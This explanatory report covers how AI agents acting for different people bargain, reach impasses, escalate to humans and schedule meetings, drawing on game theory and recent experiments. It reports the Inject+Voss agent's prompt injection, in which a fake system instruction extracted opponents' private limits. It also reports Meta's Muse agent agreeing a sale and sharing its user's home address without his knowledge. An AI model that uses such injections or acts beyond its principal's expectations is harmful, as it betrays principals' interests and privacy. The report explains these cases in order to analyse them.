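# How disagreements between AI agents acting for different people are settled, and when humans are called in

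## What a dispute between two people's agents is

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as sending messages, filling in forms, booking appointments or negotiating prices. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. When two principals each leave a matter to their agents, the agents deal with each other and sometimes cannot agree. Somebody or some rule then has to decide what happens.

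In *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) wrote that software agents were on their way and asked how they would cooperate, compete and negotiate with one another. The survey *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making* divides research on this question into two kinds. In the first, the agents share a problem. Moehlman and Lesser, for instance, had agents with different constraints negotiate a workable plan for fighting fires. Disagreement between those agents is a planning problem, since all of them are working to put the fire out. In the second kind, the agents are self-interested, and a plan that is good for one may be bad for another.

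Two people's agents are self-interested in this sense, but on behalf of their principals. Each answers to a single principal, holds private information, such as how badly its principal wants the deal, and can agree only to what its principal has authorised (its mandate). Nobody has authority over both agents. If two employees' assistants clash over a meeting room, a manager can allot the room, but a stranger who buys a bicycle from another stranger shares no manager with the counterparty (the agent and principal on the other side, together).

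Consumers can already use such agents. Meta released one in September 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it can negotiate on a person's behalf and keep working after the person closes the app, but asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase. It passed 500,000 users in its first week, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. A smaller product, Blockit, schedules meetings. Trend Hunter's *AI-Powered Calendar Assistants* says each user's agent follows that user's rules about which appointments can move, and the agents coordinate directly. *Blockit AI*, a page by the investor Sequoia Capital, describes this slightly differently, saying that when both people are customers, "the agent sees both calendars". If that is accurate, the two users are in effect relying on one shared system, and much of the information is no longer private to either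 side.

Most personal agents still face a human or a company's system on the other side. Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's personal assistants, called Dots, could not yet talk to each other, and that OpenAI wanted this but was not actively working on it. The nearest example of two people's agents dealing with each other is an experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items. They could not go back to their humans for approval or advice. Anthropic notes in a footnote that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

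### A meeting and a bicycle

Two small cases are enough to define the terms. In the first, Ana and Ben need to meet and are both free in the same two time slots. Each slot disrupts each of them to a different degree.

| Slot | Cost to Ana | Cost to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Thursday | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Ana prefers Tuesday by 4 points and Ben prefers Thursday by 6, so Thursday is better for the pair by 2. Neither agent can see this, because Ana's agent knows only the 2 and the 6, and Ben's knows only the 7 and the 1. If Ben's agent reports a 7, Ana's agent cannot tell whether Ben has a real clash or his agent is claiming one to get Thursday. The last column also depends on a point meaning the same to both people, which an employer could decree but Ana and Ben would have to agree on.

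In the second case, a seller will take no less than 100 for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay no more than 140. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The zone of agreement is the set of terms that both prefer to no deal, here the prices between 100 and 140. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 100 and the buyer gains 140 − *p*, so the price affects how the gains are divided but not their total, which is always 40. At a price of 105, for example, the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 35. If they fail to agree, they lose the whole 40.

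The disagreement point is what each side gets if they don't reach an agreement. For the bicycle, the seller keeps the bicycle, the buyer keeps the money, and both gain nothing. Reservation values depend on the disagreement point. If another buyer makes a firm offer of 110, the seller's floor rises to 110 and the zone shrinks to 110–140. For Ana and Ben, the disagreement point is no meeting. If the meeting is worth more than 7 to each of them, both slots lie in the zone, and they disagree only about which one to choose. If it were worth just 5 to Ana, Thursday would fall outside the zone, because its inconvenience to her, 6, would exceed the value of the meeting.

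An impasse is a negotiation that has stopped without agreement. It can happen even when a deal is possible. For example, the seller's agent may refuse to go below 130 and the buyer's agent may refuse to go above 110, even though both principals would accept either price.

Escalation means handing a decision from an agent to a human or some other authority, and it can happen without an impasse. In the study *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), two agents divide firewood, food and water for two users. One agent was offered two of the three units of firewood, but its user had hoped for all three. The agent did not know whether the offer was good enough, so it decided to ask the user whether to accept or negotiate further.

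Project Deal included the sale of a real bicycle, a ten-year-old folding one in need of repair. The seller's agent suggested 75 dollars, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they agreed on 65. In a parallel run with the same bicycle, buyer and seller, a weaker model represented the seller and got 38 dollars. If the agents kept to their instructions both times, both prices lay in the zone of agreement, and the choice of model alone shifted 27 dollars from the seller to the buyer. Anthropic found the same tendency across the experiment, but participants did not seem to notice it. So the absence of a dispute between agents is weak evidence that a principal got a good deal.

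### Why agents fail to agree, and when a human can help

Two agents stuck at offers of 130 and 110 may be stuck for different reasons, and whether calling a human helps depends on the reason. Five causes are worth distinguishing, and humans reliably resolve two of them: missing authority and an unclear mandate.

Sometimes no terms are acceptable to both sides. If the buyer would pay at most 90 and the seller would accept no less than 100, no price suits both, and the best the agents can do is find this out quickly and stop. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for cooperation in a general class of interactions, so in a well-specified setting the lack of a deal can be provable. A human ruling on the price cannot help, because an arbitrator who imposed 95 would leave both the buyer and the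 seller 5 worse off than no sale. A human can start what amounts to a new negotiation, for instance by adding a lock and a set of lights to the sale, or by deciding on reflection that the bicycle is worth less to her than she had told her agent.

More often, probably, acceptable terms exist, but the agents can't see them because neither knows the other side's limit. The seller's agent insists on 130 and the buyer's agent on 110 because each hopes to get its price. Neither can safely reveal its true limit, because the other would then push the price to that limit. (Agents do sometimes reveal their limits. In Project Deal, the agent that wanted a bike announced in its opening post that it had up to 100 dollars to spend.) Asking only one of the humans adds little. The seller, for example, has already told her agent that her limit is 100, and she knows no more than it does about the buyer's limit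 of 140. She can end the impasse by conceding, but she then gets a worse price. Bringing in both humans may work better if they know and trust each other, but they have the same motive to exaggerate as their agents had.

Missing authority is much easier to resolve. Suppose the seller, being cautious, told her agent not to go below 125, and the buyer capped his agent at 120. The principals' zone of agreement is 40 wide, but their agents' limits are 5 apart. One short question closes the gap if the seller then allows 120 or the buyer allows 125. But only an agent's own principal can give that permission, and the seller's agent can't tell whether the buyer's agent lacks authority to go above 120, the buyer will not pay more, or the agent is bluffing.

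An unclear mandate is a different problem, because the agent may not know that it has a question to ask. The best-known case so far is that of Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story, the agent agreed a deal, gave out his home address and told the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" without his knowledge. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he set it up, but he still expected it to ask before accepting a particular offer. According to the reconstruction in SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, the setting allowed the agent to keep sending buyers messages from a template that contained the address he had entered. Meta's review found no breach of its privacy rules. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address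 on marketplace* attributes the problem to the difference between permitting a task and approving each action within it. That seems right, though the screenshots do not establish why the agent acted as it did.

A principal can clarify unclear instructions if the agent asks before it commits him to anything. Some lack of clarity is hard to avoid. In Project Deal, the agents worked from interviews of under ten minutes, and one bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic later ran an experiment in which agents for 201 employees swapped books. Exame reports that the company had difficulty with a step that comes before bargaining, which is learning a person's tastes well enough to choose something they would like. Robb's agent also made an error that clearer instructions would not have prevented. On another item, it suggested he would take 100 dollars less than the clear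 minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error.

The remaining cause arises after the agents have agreed, when the parties differ over whether someone kept the deal. The buyer of Robb's keyboard had a price, an address and a time. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, he arrived at about 9:15 in the evening, waited until 9:38, and left Robb a negative rating. He thought Robb had broken a promise that Robb did not think he had made. People can repair this with good will, as these two did, and the buyer later came back and bought something else. Without good will, each principal is a judge in his own case, and they need a reliable record and perhaps an outsider to read it. Here, the buyer could not tell from the chat which messages came from a person. IDM's *AI Agents Could Soon Be Making Deals With Each Other* summarises legal analysis on the same point: an agent must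 be traceable to a person or company that answers for it, and the law has some precedent, since Air Canada failed in 2024 when it tried to disown what its chatbot had told a customer.

### Four ways a dispute can end

The agents may settle the dispute themselves. They could split the difference between 130 and 110 and agree on 120 for the bicycle, or use a more careful bargaining formula. It is an open question how much principals will let agents settle alone. The Indian Express describes a chatroom gathering of 14 agents where one challenged the others to name a decision they could make together without their humans. If nobody could, it wrote, "we are discussing protocol theater."

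A default rule, fixed in advance, may instead decide the outcome when the agents do not. The rule "Take the earliest common slot" immediately gives Ana and Ben Tuesday without bothering either of them, but Tuesday's total inconvenience is 9, compared with 7 for Thursday. If nobody has written a rule and the agents stop negotiating, the disagreement point acts as the default, so the bicycle stays in the garage.

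The principals, Ana and Ben, may settle the dispute themselves. Escalation is one-sided if only Ana hears about the problem and two-sided if Ben does too. Either way, it takes time and interrupts whoever is asked, which can easily outweigh the gain from selling a keyboard listed at 15 Canadian dollars.

Or a third party may step in. A mediator proposes terms that both sides remain free to refuse. An arbitrator, who may be a person or a piece of software, makes a decision that binds them. Someone must have given the arbitrator that power beforehand. After Project Deal, Anthropic judged that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet".

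### Who escalates?

Inside a company, a dispute goes up until it reaches a manager with authority over both sides. Ana and Ben have no such manager. Ana's agent can interrupt Ana, but to reach Ben it has to ask Ben's agent to interrupt him, and it cannot check whether that happened.

The emerging technical standards share this structure. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing a Personal Agent Protocol for agents that deal with businesses. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* reports that the consumer decides what access to give the agent, while the company limits what agents can do with it. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* notes that without such a protocol, a business has no standard way to know what the customer approved. Signed mandates could fill that gap, but they would show what a principal has already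 authorised, not what she would say if asked.

In the bicycle example, the two cautious mandates, 125 and 120, leave a gap of 5. Either human can close it, but whoever does gives up the 5. An agent that serves only the seller therefore has a reason to wait for the buyer's agent to ask its human, and the buyer's agent has the same reason to wait for the seller's. If both wait, the pair loses 40 over a difference of 5. The problem is worse with the meeting, because Thursday is the better outcome for the two together but needs Ana's consent, and only her own agent can ask her. She would bear both the interruption and a slot that is 4 points worse for her. If both agents ask their humans at once, the answers may cross, with Ana accepting Thursday just as Ben accepts Tuesday.

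One way around this is to treat both sides the same. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, a deal stays tentative until both users consent to it. This rule establishes who must approve an agreement, but not whom to call in when the agents haven't reached one.

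## Bargaining procedures that agents can finish on their own

The simplest way to end a dispute is for the two agents to keep bargaining until they agree. They need a procedure for this, meaning rules about who may propose what and when. Mohammad, in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, sorts recent research on such procedures into two main lines. One looks for better strategies for the simplest procedure, alternating offers. The other designs more elaborate procedures that need a trusted third party to run them. Agents acting for strangers may have no third party that both sides trust, so they will probably start with alternating offers.

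### Taking turns

One agent makes an offer. The other accepts it, which ends the bargaining, or rejects it and makes a counteroffer. The rules don't force them to finish, but losses from delay push them towards a deal. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what two perfectly rational bargainers would do if each knew the other's limit and each lost something by waiting.

Suppose each round of delay makes any gain worth a tenth less to both sides. Economists write this as a discount factor, δ = 0.9. The side making an offer only has to leave the other side as much as it could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later. If the proposer's share of the gains is *x*, the responder could have *x* next round, which is worth δ*x* now. The proposer keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ), or about 53%. In the bicycle sale there is 40 to divide, so a seller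 who moves first gets 21 and the price is 121. If the buyer moves first, the price is 119. Either way, they agree in the first round.

Patience matters more than moving first. If the seller's discount factor is 0.95 and the buyer's stays at 0.9, a seller who moves first gets 69% of the gains, and the price rises to about 128. More patient buyers also obtained lower prices in a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations, cited in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026).

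An AI agent has no patience of its own, so its principal can choose how patient it should be. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts and gave each side a discount factor in its instructions. These settings explained 90% of the variation in the split. A principal in a hurry could therefore gain by instructing its agent to be patient. But both agents could see both settings, and it's less clear what happens when one side can't verify the other's patience.

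### Conceding by rule

Rubinstein's bargainers settle at once because they have nothing to find out. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Rosenschein and Zlotkin described a step-by-step procedure, which they named the monotonic concession protocol, and paired it with a rule they named the Zeuthen strategy. The basic ideas go back at least to the 1950s, as Endriss points out in *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006).

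In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. If one agent's proposal gives the other side at least as much as that side asked for, they have a deal. Otherwise, each agent must either repeat its proposal in the next round or make one that is better for the other side. If both repeat their proposals, the negotiation ends without a deal.

The protocol leaves open which agent should move. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested in 1930 that it should be the side less willing to risk a breakdown. An agent's willingness to risk conflict is

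(gain from its own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from its own offer.

Say the seller asks 135 and the buyer offers 110. The seller would gain 35 at 135 and 10 at 110, so her figure is (35 − 10)/35 = 0.71. The buyer would gain 30 at 110 and 5 at 135, so his is (30 − 5)/30 = 0.83. The seller expects to gain more by holding out for 135 than by accepting 110 as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 71%. The buyer can tolerate a chance of up to 83%, so the seller, who can tolerate less, concedes.

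She should concede just enough to make the buyer's figure lower than hers, which here means asking for less than 130. In whole numbers, the negotiation then runs as follows.

| Seller asks | Buyer offers | Seller's willingness | Buyer's willingness | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 110 | 0.71 | 0.83 | Seller |
| 129 | 110 | 0.66 | 0.63 | Buyer |
| 129 | 112 | 0.59 | 0.61 | Seller |
| 127 | 112 | 0.56 | 0.54 | Buyer |

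After ten concessions the seller asks 121 and the buyer offers 120. It is the seller's turn to concede again, and they agree on 120.

The rule has two weaknesses. When both figures are equal, both agents should concede, but an agent that expects the other to follow the rule does better by refusing. If both refuse, they miss a deal that one more concession would have secured. The larger problem is that the seller's agent can't calculate the buyer's 0.83 without knowing that his limit is 140. If it has to rely on the buyer's agent for that limit, the buyer's agent can report 125, and the rule then leads to a price of about 112.

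### The Nash solution

The price of 120 results from Zeuthen's rule, not just from the opening offers. Under the rule, the side whose proposal gives the smaller product of the two sides' gains always concedes, so the agents move towards the price at which that product is highest. The product is 35 × 5 = 175 at 135 and 10 × 30 = 300 at 110, so the side proposing 135 concedes. For the bicycle the product is (*p* − 100)(140 − *p*), which peaks at 120 with a value of 400.

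John Nash had proposed that point as the solution to bargaining in general in 1950. He did not describe how people haggle. He listed four properties that a reasonable settlement should have and proved that only the outcome with the highest product has all of them:

- No other outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- Two sides in identical positions get the same.
- Measuring one side's gains in different units changes nothing.
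- Taking away options that the two sides would not have chosen changes nothing.

The property about units helps Ana and Ben, who had no way to tell whether a point meant the same to both of them. Suppose the meeting is worth 10 to each. Tuesday then leaves Ana with 8 and Ben with 3, a product of 24, and Thursday leaves them with 4 and 9, a product of 36. If Ana's points are really worth three of Ben's, the products become 72 and 108, and Thursday still wins. Adding the gains instead would have switched the answer to Tuesday. (Strictly, Nash allowed lotteries, and the product is slightly higher, at 37.5, if Tuesday gets a one-in-four chance. Most people would just take Thursday.)

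The last property on the list is the most disputed. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with the requirement that a side must not lose when the range of possible gains improves in its favour. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the bicycle sale, each side could gain at most 40, so the price is again 120. In less symmetrical cases, the two solutions differ.

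Nash's solution also takes the disagreement point as given. If another buyer makes the seller a firm offer of 110, the solution moves from 120 to 125, even though the first buyer values the bicycle the same. An agent can therefore get its principal a better price by finding, or inventing, an alternative. The solution also assumes that each side knows how much the other would gain from a deal, which agents acting for different people usually do not know.

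### Deals that private limits prevent

Agents that hide their limits can miss a deal that would benefit both sides, like the two stuck at 130 and 110. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can make honesty the best strategy without giving up something else.

Their theorem applies when each side's valuation is private and independent of the other's, and each side knows only the range of the other's possible values and how likely they are. The two ranges must overlap, and any value within them must be possible. Under these conditions, no procedure can meet all of the following requirements:

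- Honest reporting is each side's best policy if the other side is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.
- The sale goes through whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

Choosing a procedure in which people shade their offers does not help, because one in which they make honest offers could reach the same results.

A sales platform could meet every requirement except the one about money by charging the buyer whatever limit the seller reports and paying the seller whatever limit the buyer reports. Neither can get a better price by lying, so both report truthfully and the bicycle is sold. But the buyer pays 100 and the seller receives 140, so the platform loses 40, an amount equal to the entire gain from the sale.

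The loss can be avoided when everybody knows that a deal is possible. If the seller's limit is known to be at most 110 and the buyer's at least 120, both can always accept a fixed price of 115. The loss also shrinks as more buyers and sellers join the market. The theorem matters most when one buyer faces one seller and neither is sure that a deal is possible, which is the usual position of two agents at an impasse.

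Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson's model, also from 1983, gives an idea of how much is lost. Both sides submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade halfway between the two. Let the seller's value *s* and the buyer's value *b* each lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, both follow a straight-line formula:

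- the buyer bids ⅔*b* + 1/12
- the seller asks ⅔*s* + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. That happens in 28% of pairings, although a trade would benefit both sides in 50%. The missed trades are those with the smallest gains, so the procedure still captures 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised procedure does better in this case. A price fixed in advance at 1/2, which each side can accept or reject, captures 75%.

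Suppose the bicycle in this model can be worth anything from 0 to 200 to each side. A seller whose limit is 100 asks about 117, a buyer whose limit is 140 bids 110, and there is no sale. Neither made a mistake, since each gave up some chance of a deal in return for a better price if the deal went through.

Replacing the two agents with the two humans doesn't solve this by itself, since the humans have the same reasons to hide their limits. People also aren't clearly better at finding deals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several frontier models in the same multi-player bargaining games. The people and the models achieved similar total gains within their groups. Humans help when they bring something the theorem doesn't account for, such as a written offer from somebody else that the seller can show the buyer.

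### How language models bargain

The theory assumes bargainers who calculate perfectly, but the language models in early experiments fell far short of that. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each buyer's agent had one of five budget levels, the lowest below the seller's cost. Some buyers' agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price. Zhu and colleagues counted a negotiation as deadlocked if it reached 30 rounds with neither a deal nor a refusal, and deadlocks were most common among weaker buyer models with low budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. Some agents also told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the list price. These models are now old, so the figures are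 mainly of historical interest.

Agents did better in later tests. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. Each agent knew its own limit and some past prices, made formal offers separate from its messages, and could quit. When a deal was possible, the agents reached one in 86% to 98% of negotiations, depending on the model and its role, and accepted a losing price in under 1%. When no deal was possible, they usually refused, but GPT-4.1 as seller took a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. A strong opponent can evidently talk a weaker agent past its limit, which is arguably worse for the principal than no deal.

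Liang and Xu's agents agreed even more often, in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations. Their task was easier in that only the buyer had private information and the instructions spelled out the payoffs. The weakest tier of models still accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the strongest. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Under the discounting that Liang and Xu imposed, this delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gains, but they treat that as a stress test rather than an estimate of the real losses from waiting. Software can finish three rounds very quickly, so extra rounds should reduce the gains only slightly unless something slow, such as human approval, comes between them.

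How often agents reach a deal depends heavily on the instructions people give them. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same underlying model and took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the first version of the paper, the agent with the best combined results reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals, while those with dominant instructions had longer conversations and more impasses. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from one that had been told to use ruthless tactics.

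However, among negotiations that ended in a deal, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Being friendly is also different from conceding. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the buyer that conceded fastest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the worst prices and the fewest deals, while o3 did best on both. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit and then conceded quickly. A principal who wants few impasses and a decent price should probably ask for an agent that is polite, opens high and is still willing to make concessions.

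Project Deal most clearly measures how much a better model is worth to a real person. Anthropic ran its employees' marketplace four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents took turns in random order on Slack and haggled in ordinary language, with no fixed protocol. Deals in the real run totaled just over 4,000 dollars.

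In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Among items that sold at least twice across the four runs, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less, which are large differences given a median price of 12 dollars. Yet of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the bundle that Haiku had got them. Project Deal is good evidence about the gap between models but weak evidence about impasse, partly because the marketplace was friendly and the participants were volunteers and colleagues. The unsold items also can't be used to measure how often bargaining failed, since many of them may have drawn no offer.

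Liang and Xu found a similar gap between stronger and weaker models from one company, but not across companies. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. *LLM Rationalis?*, a comparison of four models with human negotiators, reports that more capable models don't negotiate better. Its models opened at the extremes of the zone of agreement regardless of their bargaining power. The lack of improvement with capability is hard to reconcile with Liang and Xu's results on loss-making contracts, which improved steeply with capability. Perhaps models learn to respect a limit well before they learn to judge an opponent's position.

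Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, which seems to conflict with the results of Vaccaro and colleagues. This is most likely because 69 people trading cheap items with coworkers produced too little data and too little conflict to reveal such an effect.

One agent in the competition, Inject+Voss, tried to get its opponents to reveal their private limits. It sent them what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to final and promising that the answers "will not be visible to me". Some opponents complied. This is prompt injection, text that an AI agent mistakes for a command from its own side. An agent that falls for it gives the other side private information that can be used against its principal. Inject+Voss claimed more value than almost any other agent, but its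 opponents rated it among the worst in the competition.

### When to stop

Agents don't get tired, so without a stopping rule, two of them could repeat offers of 130 and 110 indefinitely. The monotonic concession protocol prevents this by ending as soon as neither side concedes. If it also requires each concession to be at least 1, a gap of 25 can last no more than 25 rounds. Alternating offers has no such rule, so designers add a limit. Zhu and colleagues allowed 30 rounds, and Bergemann and colleagues allowed 10. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts a negotiation as successful only if the agents agree within a limit on turns or time.

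A low limit on the number of offers can cut off agents that were about to agree. With a limit of ten offers in total, the Zeuthen negotiation above would stop with the seller at 123 and the buyer at 118.

A limit on the number of offers also changes the price if both sides know it. The last offer is take-it-or-leave-it, so whoever makes it has the stronger position, and both sides take that into account from the first round. If Rubinstein's bargainers have a discount factor of 0.9 and the seller opens, the price is 121 with no limit. With a limit of ten offers, the buyer makes the last one and the price falls to about 114. With nine, the seller makes the last one and the price rises to about 129. The choice between nine and ten offers therefore moves the price by about 15, though the principals are unlikely to ask about it. A protocol can avoid this by ending at random. A 10% chance of ending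 after each rejection has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, so the price is again 121 if the bargainers have no other reason to avoid delay.

An agent should also be able to quit before it reaches the limit. The deadlocks that Zhu and colleagues examined mostly came from buyers' agents that wouldn't refuse a deal they couldn't afford. Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents an explicit command to end the negotiation, but Gemini 2.5 Flash as buyer missed nearly 14% of the possible deals, partly because it ended negotiations more often. "Stop if the seller says her price is final" is therefore risky, because sellers say this when it isn't true. A safer instruction is to quit after the other side has refused to move for several rounds. If the principal would rather have a poor deal than none, the agent should make one last offer at the edge of its mandate before quitting.

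However the negotiation ends, software outside the language model should check the price before an acceptance becomes binding. A few lines of ordinary code can block a sale below the seller's limit of 100, however persuasive the other agent is. Liang and Xu consider this kind of check necessary for weaker models. It seems worth having for stronger ones too, given how easy it is to add and how GPT-4.1 fared against o3.

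Zhu and colleagues' experiment recorded a negotiation that reached its limit as a refusal, which left both sides with their disagreement point of zero. A different fallback would have changed the offers as well as the outcome, because each agent would have compared them with a value other than zero.

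## Settling calendar conflicts: who moves an appointment

Two agents that disagree on a price can meet halfway, but agents choosing between Tuesday and Thursday can't settle on Wednesday if neither of the people they act for is free that day. Because most working weeks are already partly full, a new meeting often fits only if somebody moves an older one, and the older meeting's new time has to fit the calendars of the people in it.

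In *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem*, Modi and Veloso (2005) describe agents that keep private calendars but must agree on meeting times. A schedule is valid if everyone in a meeting enters it in the same slot and nobody has two meetings at once. New meetings arrive one at a time, so the agents have to change an existing schedule instead of computing a new one. An agent may tell only a meeting's participants about it.

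The privacy condition makes this hard because no single agent can see the whole chain of conflicts. Suppose Ana can free Tuesday only by moving a talk with Carla, and Carla can agree only by moving a call with Dev. Ben's agent has no information about Carla's call, and Dev's agent has none about Ben.

### Three procedures

Researchers have proposed procedures that differ mainly in how much each agent must reveal. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University test of scheduling agents, includes three of these procedures, written in ordinary code, for comparison with language models. In each procedure, one participant's agent acts as initiator.

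Under full disclosure, the initiator asks every other agent how inconvenient each slot would be for its principal. A free slot scores 0, a slot with a movable errand scores higher depending on how hard the errand is to move, and some slots are impossible. The initiator adds up the scores and announces the slot with the lowest total. Ana's agent would get totals of 9 for Tuesday and 7 for Thursday, and choose Thursday. This takes only two messages per person, but Ben's agent has to reveal how inconvenient every slot in his week is to arrange one meeting. Crawford and Veloso (2004), in *Opportunities for Learning in Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling*, built a version that discloses less, an "open negotiator" that shares all of a person's free slots but not how inconvenient the others are.

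Yes-or-no proposals, which Zou and colleagues adapted from a 2004 paper by Modi and Veloso, reveal much less. The initiator proposes one slot, and the other agents answer only whether it is possible. If they all say yes, the initiator confirms the slot; otherwise, it tries the next one. An agent can say yes to a slot that already holds a meeting if a displacement rule lets the new meeting replace the old one. The old meeting's initiator then looks for a new time, and if it finds none, the old meeting goes back to its original slot.

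In this version, the initiator proposes days in calendar order. Ben can manage Tuesday, although the inconvenience to him is 7, so his agent accepts and the initiator never proposes Thursday. If initiators could choose the order, whoever called the meeting would get their preferred day.

Farhadi and Jennings proposed something in between in 2021. The initiator offers a few slots at once, and the other agents score each one from 0 (impossible) to 11 (free). The less convenient an agent says a slot is, the more points it gives the initiator. A score of 4 means giving up 7 points, a score of 10 means giving up 1, and an 11 means giving up none. The initiator then returns some points to the person whose score it selected, based on how inconvenient the chosen slot is, with a small bonus for flexibility.

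Suppose Ana's agent offers both days and Ben's agent scores Tuesday 4 and Thursday 10, in line with his true inconvenience of 7 and 1. Ben pays 8 points. Ana's agent has to return all 8 if it picks Tuesday, but only 2 if it picks Thursday. Thursday leaves Ana with 6 more points than Tuesday would, which outweighs her extra inconvenience of 4 if she values a point and a unit of inconvenience equally. The payments therefore lead her agent to take Ben's inconvenience into account.

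At least as Zou and colleagues implemented them, the rules let an agent falsely call a slot impossible without paying for it. Ben's agent could give Tuesday a 0, get Thursday, and pay nothing on balance. This gap did not affect their results, because they assumed that all agents report truthfully.

The initiator also has to decide how many slots to offer. If each slot has a 40% chance of suiting everybody, offering one works 40% of the time and offering three works 78% of the time, but offering three reveals more of the initiator's week. Zou and colleagues tested both broad and narrow offers. The table shows the results for the 45 tasks in which some appointments were more inconvenient to move than others. Excess cost is how much more inconvenience the agents' schedule caused than the best possible one, and privacy loss estimates how much the agents learned about when other people were busy.

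| Procedure | Meetings placed | Excess cost | Messages | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 100% | 0.32 | 2.0 | 12.4 |
| Broad offers | 99% | 0.46 | 2.8 | 23.6 |
| Narrow offers | 49% | 2.08 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Yes or no | 63% | 3.64 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

Every one of these meetings was possible, but the two discreet procedures often failed to arrange them because they revealed so little. Broad offers revealed more than full disclosure did, probably because they show everyone part of the initiator's calendar, whereas under full disclosure only the initiator learns anything.

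In these runs, a new meeting could displace an existing one only if the existing one had fewer participants. Every meeting had three, so this never happened, and the yes-or-no result doesn't test displacement.

### Which meeting gives way

In 2005, Modi and Veloso tested rules for displacing meetings in a simulated office of 32 people with 50 time slots in the week. The eight most senior people had calendars 90% full, and calendars at the three levels below were 70%, 50% and 30% full. The agents had to schedule a new four-person meeting and find another time for every meeting they displaced. Modi and Veloso ran each rule 500 times.

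| When an old meeting gives way | Failed runs | Average messages |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 77% | 2,843 |
| Never | about half | 80 |
| If it has fewer participants | 28% | 38 |
| If it is easier to reschedule | 2% | 49 |

Always giving way did worst because each displaced meeting displaced others. In over 350 of the runs, more than 16 meetings had to move, and every failure came from running out of time. The rule about participants prevents such long chains because a meeting can displace only smaller ones. A new meeting of four can cause at most nine moves if every meeting has at least two people.

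The most successful rule estimates how hard it would be to find a meeting another time. If one participant's calendar is 90% full and the other's is 40% full, a given slot is free for both with a probability of 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. For two people whose calendars are 30% full, the figure is 49%, so their meeting should give way. (The formula in the paper gives the easier meeting the higher "difficulty", but the explanation next to it makes clear which one should move.)

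This rule is efficient but puts the burden on whoever has the emptier calendar, which in this office means the junior staff. It also gives people a reason to fill their calendars with fake appointments. And a low failure rate doesn't show that people are happy. Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2024) list repeated rescheduling among the inefficiencies of existing scheduling tools, and a person whose meetings are always the easy ones to move will be rescheduled often.

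### When Ana exaggerates

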